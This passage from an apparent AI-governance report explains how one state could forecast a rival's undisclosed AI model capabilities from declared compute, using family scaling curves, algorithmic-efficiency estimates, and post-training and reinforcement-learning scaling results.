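| Four (up to 7 billion) | 7.7 times | 79.7% | 73–85% | 5.7 |
| Three (up to 4 billion) | 23 times | 83.5% | 66–93% | 55 |

All four intervals contain the true score of 77.2 percent. But the interval from three models would be too wide to help State A much, and at 10²⁶ FLOP it would be almost useless.

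The intervals are probably still too narrow, because they are calculated as if the S-shaped curve were right and models deviated from it only at random. All four forecasts are too high, which suggests a systematic error. One possible cause is that the 72-billion-parameter model had fewer training tokens than the three models above it in the table. Another is that the curve rises towards 100 percent, which actual scores won't do if some of the questions are faulty.

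### Borrowing information from other families

Most developers have not released seven models of one generation. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, deal with this by giving every family the same slopes and letting only the intercept differ. They describe each skill of a model as:

skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N · log D

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The three β constants differ by skill but are the same for all families, so data from many developers can determine them. The α constants measure how efficiently one family turns its inputs into each skill, and a single released model is enough to estimate them.

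Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks by giving it only the smallest model of a family and predicting the scores of the larger ones. Its errors were often smaller than those of simpler methods, including a curve based on compute alone. On some benchmarks, a version with the same intercept for every family did about as well, so knowing the developer doesn't always improve the predictions.

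Sloth usefully separates parameters from tokens. In its fitted model, reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on the number of tokens, while knowledge depended strongly on both. Two of State B's models could therefore have the same training compute but different reasoning ability, and State A could not detect the difference from compute figures alone.

Borrowed slopes can also be wrong for a particular family. Suppose State A had only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model and took its slope from the smallest and largest Llama 2 models. It would predict 84 percent for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, almost 7 points too high. Sloth should usually do better than this cruder method because it averages over many families.

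*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Sloth, adds prediction intervals. It treats each family's efficiency as a random draw from a distribution shared by all families. When State B has released only one or two models, the estimate of its efficiency stays close to the average, and each further model moves it closer to State B's own results. The interval reflects the remaining uncertainty about both State B's efficiency and the fitted constants.

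Cai and colleagues' dataset has 285 models in 170 families, fewer than two per family on average. There are so many families partly because they count a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, reasoning that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. State A should also separate the two. If State B has released only base models, a line fitted to them is little help in predicting the capabilities of a finished model that has had extensive post-training.

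None of this helps with tests on which State B's small models score zero. In an extreme example from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, an ordinary curve through the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100 percent on AIME, a maths competition, but it scored 12 percent. After giving the same two small models parts of the solutions as hints, the researchers forecast the large model's score to within 3 points. Across all the model families and tests in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

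State A could use this method because the method requires access only to the released models. State A would have to write its own test with worked solutions, perhaps for finding flaws in industrial software. It would also need the undisclosed model's parameter count, because the study measured the released families by size, not compute.

The study also suggests that random variation between training runs affects how accurate the forecasts are. In one set of forecasts for the Delphi models, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers had several runs with different random starting points at most compute levels, and 10.2 points when they had one run per level. Developers normally release one model of each size, so State A could not average out this variation.

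### New generations

A developer's line can move when the developer changes its methods, but the size and even the direction of the move are hard to predict. The scores collected by Ruan and colleagues include several examples.

Qwen and its successor Qwen1.5 each include a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. These models scored 77.4 and 77.2 percent on MMLU, so a line fitted to the older generation would have needed almost no change to fit the newer one.

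The curve for StarCoder, a family of programming models, did shift on MMLU. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 used about a third less compute than the largest first-generation model but scored 39 percent, against 32 for the older model. On HumanEval, the programming test, it scored 32 percent against 34. State A could see a shift on one test and wrongly assume it applies to another.

A line through the four original Llama models predicts 71 percent on MMLU for the largest Llama 2 model, which scored 70. It predicts 90 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which used 11.5 times as much compute as the largest original Llama but scored only 79. That score is within the forecast's 80 percent interval of 76 to 96 percent, so the overestimate could be chance. But Meta also changed how it used its compute. It trained the Llama 3 model on about 214 tokens per parameter, ten times the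 ratio for the largest original Llama, and training at such a high ratio is an inefficient way to raise a model's scores. If State B made the opposite change, State A's forecast would be too low.

### Distilled small models

Developers often train their small models partly on the outputs of larger ones. This distillation gives a small model some of the benefit of the larger model's compute, but the usual calculation from parameters and tokens leaves that compute out. As a result, the small model scores higher than its recorded compute would predict.

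Microsoft's Phi models show how much machine-written training data can matter. Phi-1.5 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU with about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the smallest Llama 2 model used 72 times as much compute to score 43.8 percent. Ruan and colleagues found that Phi was a clear outlier. They think this is probably because their compute figures leave out the compute used to generate Phi's training data. The quality of the data probably also contributed.

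The effect on State A's forecast depends on which models State B distilled. If distillation improved all the released models equally and State B trained the undisclosed model without it, the forecast would be too high. It would be more dangerous if the smallest models gained the most, because this would flatten the line and make the forecast too low.

In a hypothetical example, State B releases three models and declares 10²⁶ FLOP for a fourth. Distillation helps the smallest as much as ten times the compute would, the middle one as much as about three times, and the largest not at all:

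| Compute (FLOP) | Score without distillation | Score State A sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 12% | 27% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 38% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 50% |
| 10²⁶ (undisclosed) | 88% | Not available |

A line through the log-odds of the scores State A sees predicts 73 percent for the undisclosed model, 15 percentage points too low. Because the three data points lie exactly on that line, the formula for the prediction interval would give a width of zero, so State A would have no sign of the error.

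State A could ask State B to declare which of its released models learned from larger ones, and State A could then leave those out of the fit. But this would often remove the small models, leaving too few points to fit a line. Adding the larger model's compute to the small model's would not fix the problem, because the small model doesn't gain all of the larger one's capabilities.

### Released models that differ from the rest

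Even without distillation, the released models may be a poor guide to the one State B withholds. A developer may release models small enough for the public to run and design its largest model differently, for example as a mixture-of-experts model. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for differences in efficiency within a family or test questions that leaked into the training data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* notes that only Delphi, of the five families it studied, was explicitly built as a series with one data recipe, so it is unclear how much of the forecasting error came from the families themselves.

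State B also chooses which models to release. If it knows that State A is fitting a line to them, it could hold back the models that show its methods at their best, without having to lie about any model's compute.

### When to use a family curve

A family curve is most useful when the rival differs a lot from other developers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model scored 77.2 percent on MMLU. Ruan and colleagues list six models from other developers that were trained with between 5 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and those models scored between 55 and 76 percent. Someone who knew only the Qwen1.5 model's compute would probably have guessed a score in that range. The forecast from five smaller Qwen1.5 models was less than 3 points off.

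Conditions for that comparison were favourable. The five models were from one generation and all scored above chance on the test, and the target had less than four times the compute of the largest of them. If State B has released only one or two models, State A would do better to estimate the slope from many model families and use State B's models to set the intercept, as Sloth does. If State B has released none, State A has only the pooled curve to use.

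If the undisclosed model has a hundred times the compute of anything State B has released, a pooled curve may be more reliable than State B's own, because it can include other developers' models of about that size. State A could make a forecast from each curve and widen its interval if the two differ greatly. The age of the released models adds further error, because State B has probably improved its methods since it trained them, and State A would have to estimate by how much.

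## Measurements of algorithmic efficiency gains

A given amount of declared compute implies a more capable model each year, because developers get more out of each FLOP. Suppose State A fits a curve of capability against compute to models from 2026, and State B declares a new training run in 2028. If State A reads the new model's capability off the old curve, its prediction will be too low because it leaves out two years of better algorithms and data.

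The usual correction is to convert declared compute into effective compute, the amount that the older methods would have needed. On a chart of capability against compute, as the researcher Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a better method shifts the line to the left. If the shift grows by the same factor every year, the formula is:

effective compute = C × g^t

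C is the declared compute and t is the number of years since the reference date. The efficiency gain, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year.

The table applies the formula to a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP, two years after the reference date. The last column converts the correction into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the Llama models' average of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute.

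| Yearly gain g | g² | Effective compute (FLOP) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 10²⁷ | 18 |
| 20 | 400 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 23 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 32 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on this index. Depending on g, State A could therefore underestimate its rival by anywhere from a quarter of that gap to considerably more than the full gap. Published estimates of g cover the whole range in the table.

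### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University. They found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, but that growth in compute had still contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. The estimate covers only pre-training and models up to 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

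It also relied on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Epoch AI cites a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues used the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of loss. Their calculation had four steps:

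1. Within each of three Llama families, they fitted a line, ability = k · ln(C) + b. The slope k averaged 0.168.
2. They used that slope to calculate b for other models. This is the part of a model's ability that its compute does not explain.
3. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year.
4. They converted this into a saving in compute: g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

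The slope is the weak point of this estimate because it comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 slope alone gives a yearly gain (g) of 4, and the Llama 3.1 slope alone gives 20. When Ho and colleagues took the slope from all models with compute figures, g fell to 2.7. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope fitted across all of them counts some of the gain from better methods as a gain from compute.

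State A therefore has to take its slope and its yearly efficiency gain from the same fit. In the fit to all models, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points, so a 2.7-fold yearly gain adds about 10 points over two years. If State A combined that slope with the sixfold yearly gain from the Llama fit, it would add 19 points, because it would count some of the improvement twice.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the highest headline figure. MIRI used models released between 2023 and 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it selected the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and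 by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average of the lines.

The yearly gains from individual lines ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000. The steepest line started with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. That drop reflects how much more compute xAI used for Grok 3 than that level required, rather than a week's improvement in methods, though the line stays very steep without Grok 3. Ho and colleagues tried a similar approach as a check, got yearly gains from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, and considered it unreliable. They point out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release with about a fifth of the compute, which would naively extrapolate to a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million.

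A comparison of two Alibaba models makes MIRI's range seem less surprising. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40-fold per year. Part of the improvement came from letting the newer model reason at length, but the two base models were also close in ability.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a figure of about 2.5. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running openly released models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, after correcting for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among the 2024 estimate (a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3), an estimate for image recognition, and a very low estimate of the gains in language models that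 come from improvements that do not depend on scale. Tadepalli wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so the compute needed to run a model matters most. State A needs to know how efficiently State B trains models, and the pooled figure is only indirect evidence of that.

All these estimates rely on models that developers happened to release. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead ran an experiment. They chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the 2025 recipe and data together improved efficiency over those of 2019 by a factor of only 1.57 per year.

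| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho (2024) | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress among the most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress among the most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Least compute that reaches an existing level | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running a model | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |
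| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in small training runs | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Bengio and colleagues | Estimate cited in the 2026 safety report | Not given | 2–6 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The figure of 20 for MIRI is the post's overall judgement, which takes other evidence into account. The estimates are not fully independent, since several use Epoch AI's compute figures and Tadepalli's includes the 2024 result. Ho thinks the evidence supports a gain of "several times per year" but no particular number.

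### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates measure how fast developers catch up with a capability level that someone has already reached, and others measure how fast better methods advance the frontier. MIRI analyzes catching up and argues that it may be faster because a follower can train on the stronger model's outputs, knows that the goal is achievable, and may have learned how the leader reached it.

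Algorithmic progress at the frontier is harder to measure. Observing it directly would require training a model with old methods and today's largest compute budgets. Nobody has a reason to do this, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

The rate State A should use depends on State B's position, which is part of what State A is trying to work out. If State B is trying to match models that exist elsewhere, the catch-up rate is the right one, and State A should be prepared for a g of 10 or 20. If State B is in the lead, a lower rate is more plausible because State B has nobody to copy.

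The 2024 estimate is based on loss, so it leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. Benchmark scores reflect that work, but they also rise when developers train for the tests, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed. MIRI acknowledges that its index probably favours recent models, because it includes tasks that require software tools, and hardly anyone trained for such tasks two years earlier. The 2024 figure is therefore probably too low for State B's finished model, and MIRI's may well be too high.

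Some estimates include distilled models, which can look extremely efficient. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Yet when Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their estimate of the yearly gain fell from a factor of 6 to a factor of 5. This may mean that distillation matters less than it seems, or that their main dataset already contained distilled models, since developers often don't disclose distillation.

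MIRI argues against leaving out models trained with the help of existing models, because developers will train new models this way. State A can reasonably include them too, provided that State B has access to a stronger model. Models that reason at length before answering raise a similar problem, because they replace some training compute with compute spent when they are used.

Similar numbers can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first two are for the compute needed to train a model. The third is for the compute needed to run one, and the post attributes that decline mostly to distillation. State A could wrongly conclude that the three estimates confirm one another.

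### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption while trying to account for the 2024 paper's total, which implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the way the model keeps track of word order. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the one from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given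 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for changes they did not test, they could explain only about a 76-fold reduction at small scale.

They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more as compute grows. One is the transformer, and the other is Chinchilla's split between model size and data. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, the savings are:

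| Change | Factor saved |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of only 20. Over eleven years, a factor of 20 works out to a factor of 1.3 per year, and a factor of 3,360 to 2.1 per year. A single value of g would therefore overstate progress for small runs or understate it for large ones.

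The yearly gain also depends on which method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, only because the transformers get larger, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

State A's own curve is already based on transformers with a sensible split between model size and data, and State B also made those changes years ago. If State A applied a yearly gain measured against the methods of 2012, it would count improvements twice when estimating State B's capabilities, because the curve already includes them.

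However, the switch to transformers cannot explain the high estimates for recent years, because nearly all the models in those estimates were already transformers. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that help only at larger scale.

The size of the scale effect is also uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Their study does not cover changes since 2023, and they ran no experiments on data.

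### Better data

If efficiency had grown tenfold every year (g = 10), DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone produced such a gain, because the two models' designs are not that different. A large part of the improvement probably came from the training data.

In Patel and Han's experiment, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 from 2019 to 2025, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give. As with Gundlach and colleagues' components, State A can't estimate State B's efficiency by listing its improvements and multiplying their published savings.

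Patel and Han warn that better data may help large models less, because they have more capacity to absorb lower-quality text. They also note that their experiment understates the value of work on model design, much of which made very large training runs possible. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data was the main source of progress, but saw signs that new algorithms were beginning to contribute more.

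Efficiency gains from better data make State B's capabilities harder for State A to predict. State A could learn the complete design of State B's model and still miss most of the reason for the model's efficiency. State B's data is also harder to copy than the design, because much of it may be private or machine-written.

### What spreads between rivals and what stays secret

Many efficiency gains become public. Patel and Han could run their experiment because developers had published a new recipe and a new collection of text every year, and State A could repeat the experiment at a larger scale. Millidge mentions DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention and Muon, a newer optimiser that is starting to replace the usual one. Competing states can read the same papers and download the same models.

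The leading developers stay close to one another in capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in their data were within 0.2 units of ability, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. That puts them about four months apart. But developers can reach the same capability with very different amounts of compute, as OpenAI and xAI did with GPT-5 and Grok 4, so similar capability doesn't show that they use the same methods. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between developers after controlling for release period.

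A secret efficiency gain leads State A to underestimate State B's capabilities, just as hidden compute would. Suppose State B has an unpublished method that makes training five times more efficient, and honestly declares 10²⁵ FLOP. Its model will perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the methods State A knows, and will score about 6 points higher on Epoch's index than State A would predict. To get the same advantage by lying, State B would have to hide 80 percent of its compute. Inspectors and satellites may detect hidden chips, but no check on the compute figure would reveal a secret method, because the figure is true.

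How long such an advantage lasts depends on how fast everyone else improves. The rest of the field would need about 18 months to make up a factor of five if its efficiency improved threefold a year, and about 8 months if it improved tenfold. The pace of improvement also affects how long a limit on compute would hold back capability.

State B may also keep finding new methods and disclose none of them. If its algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year while State A assumes threefold, State A will underestimate State B's effective compute by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three.

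Methods whose benefits grow with scale are the hardest to assess from outside, even if State A's intelligence agencies find out about them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods can look unimpressive in small experiments. For example, a hypothetical method might multiply effective compute by 1 at 10²¹ FLOP, which is no gain, with the multiplier doubling for every tenfold increase in compute. State A might test it at 10²¹ FLOP and dismiss it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run using the method would match a run with 32 times as much compute that didn't use it.

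State A's best protection against error is a recent State B model whose training compute is known. State A can measure how efficient State B was when it trained that model, and then has to guess only the efficiency gains since. Ho's 80 percent range for g, the yearly efficiency multiplier, is 2 to 50, so the highest and lowest estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of 25 after one year and 625 after two. These gaps correspond to about 13 and 25 points on Epoch's index.

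State A can be more confident about the low end of such a range than the high end, because a competent developer in State B should at least be able to keep up with published methods. The developer may also have secret methods, and State A cannot use public information to put an upper limit on how far ahead those might be.

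## Capability added after pre-training and at run time

Most of the efficiency estimates above concern how well developers turn compute into a pre-trained model. State B can then improve that model with further training, put better software around it, or let it reason for longer. Some of these improvements take so little compute that they would hardly change the declared total.

### Compute-equivalent gain

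Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for comparing such improvements. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement as a given technique. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
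2. Measure its score again with the technique added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers ran no experiments and took the scores from papers that introduced the techniques, so they could often give only a minimum for the gain. In one of those papers, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second trained model chose the best one. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered without such help. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26.

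| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
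| A program that makes the model test and revise its own code | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

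A gain of 20 on one test does not mean that a model performs as if it had 20 times the training compute on every task. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, yet hardly improved at translation. Researchers may also have chosen tests that favoured their techniques. A very high figure can mean that extra training compute does little to raise that score. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million on competition maths for one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting, and they acknowledge that some of their estimates look implausibly high.

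The figures also date from 2023. Developers now routinely train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a curve that State A fits to finished models from 2026 already includes much of this improvement. State A should therefore not add the 2023 gains to that curve.

### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, software or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Until recently this stage used little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to use much more compute to train models to reason at length.

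*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, a developer that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would reach 100 percent in eight months, so Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

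By 2026, at least one company had used more compute to post-train a model than had been used to pre-train its base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports this for a coding model made by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained base as its predecessor. Cursor built a later model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It reports that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's pre-training, the total is almost seven times the compute of the base model. The 85 percent includes continued pre-training on code as well as reinforcement learning.

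Cursor is unusual because it builds only coding models and starts from another developer's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures. Pre-training still matters. Rush notes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pre-training loss led to better results from the reinforcement learning that followed.

Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate from outside. The model spends much of this stage writing out attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. In its cost calculations, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. On that assumption, DeepSeek's 100,000 chip-hours amount to 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² FLOP. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate, reported by The Decoder, put the reasoning training of R1, a close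 relative of R1-Zero, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the chips could have done in 100,000 chip-hours at full speed. R1 had some training that R1-Zero did not, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference. DeepSeek publishes more about its methods than most developers, so State A should expect even larger errors when estimating compute for a more secretive developer.

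### How predictable the returns are

Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether the results of reinforcement learning can be forecast. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after the model has been trained with reinforcement-learning compute C, and R₀ is the share before that training. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. A and B in this formula are not the two states.

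For the main test, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and measured its success on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the prediction. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts were good, but they covered small increases in compute, a factor of two in the first case and just under three in the second, and relied on results from the same training run.

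A curve of the same general shape fitted several other stable training methods, but with different constants. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. Some methods that looked better at small scale fell behind at larger scale.

The table shows how this could mislead State A. It applies the formula to two hypothetical methods that both start at 25 percent and have B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 52 percent and gets halfway there after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 61 percent and gets halfway there after 5,000.

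| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 39% | 32% |
| 8,000 | 49% | 49% |
| 32,000 | 52% | 59% |
| 128,000 | 52% | 61% |

Suppose State A uses the first method and State B the second. State A would see its own model stop improving after 32,000 GPU-hours and might conclude that any compute State B used beyond that was wasted. A single comparison at 8,000 GPU-hours would not reveal the difference.

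A more recent study found that forecasts are less reliable outside the material used for training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, once on maths alone and once on maths and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average over all tests, but much less so for individual coding and planning tests.

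They also compared the saturating curve with a straight line plotted against the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with code levelled off. So even a developer with complete early data from a run may not know whether the run is approaching a ceiling.

Performance in one area did not predict performance in others. The maths training improved the maths scores of both Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, but it moved their scores on many other tests in opposite directions. If State B declared a large amount of reinforcement learning on maths, State A could infer little from that about State B's ability to attack a power grid.

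### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute, even though GPT-5 was better at many tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. It estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same post-training budget could produce an equally good model from about $20 million of pre-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies by test.

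OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the computing capacity for experiments. Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic, whose models had been beating OpenAI's at coding.

A forecast from total compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's illustration, the total budget falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about 9. At 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every tenfold increase in compute, State A would have predicted a score almost 9 points lower for the cheaper model. But that model would have matched GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 did even better.

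The usual correction for better methods assumes a smooth yearly rate, which poorly describes a new technique that arrives all at once. It would not have been enough here, because the releases were about half a year apart and efficiency would have to grow more than 80-fold a year to make up a factor of 9 in that time.

Splitting the total into pre-training and post-training would not have helped much either. In the illustration, the post-training budget is $2 million in both cases, and post-training differs only in method. State A would have seen a rival cut pre-training by 90 percent and change nothing else.

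In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as its pre-training compute implied, which suggests that the model was not simply a failure. The relationship between compute and ability that State A relies on therefore held for GPT-4.5. It stopped being useful for ranking OpenAI's models when OpenAI changed how it spent its compute.

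The newsletter SemiAnalysis says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their pre-trained base. If that is right, a declaration of pre-training compute alone would not have changed for 18 months while the models improved considerably.

Inferring compute from a model's apparent generation would also have failed. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. The news site Transformer calculates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

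Epoch AI expects the reversal to be temporary, because once post-training takes up a large part of the compute budget, a developer can't expand it quickly without also expanding total compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. If so, total compute may again roughly rank one developer's models by capability, until training methods change again.

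### One trained model, many scores

A model's scores can change after training ends, even though its training compute is then fixed. They depend on how long the model reasons, how many attempts it gets and what software surrounds it.

Letting a model attempt a problem many times can substitute for a great deal of training. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, an early system for programming competitions. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, although the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

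If a model has the same chance p of solving a problem on every attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But a model's success rate varies a lot from problem to problem. On a task called BoxNet, the Qwen3 model that Cheng and colleagues started from succeeded in 3.8 percent of single attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it would almost certainly have solved all of them within 1,024 attempts. It solved only 34 percent, so on most problems its chance of success in a single attempt was close to zero.

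Reinforcement learning changes both a model's success rate on a single attempt and its success rate over many attempts, sometimes in opposite directions. On BoxNet, training on maths raised single-attempt success to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts to 51 percent. On the 2024 AIME maths competition, the trained model did better on single attempts but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. Whether the training made the model more capable therefore depends on how many attempts a user can make.

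The user also needs a way to recognise a success. This is fairly easy for someone looking for a flaw in power-grid software, because they can test each attempted exploit on their own copy. Failed attempts on the live network might alert the defenders.

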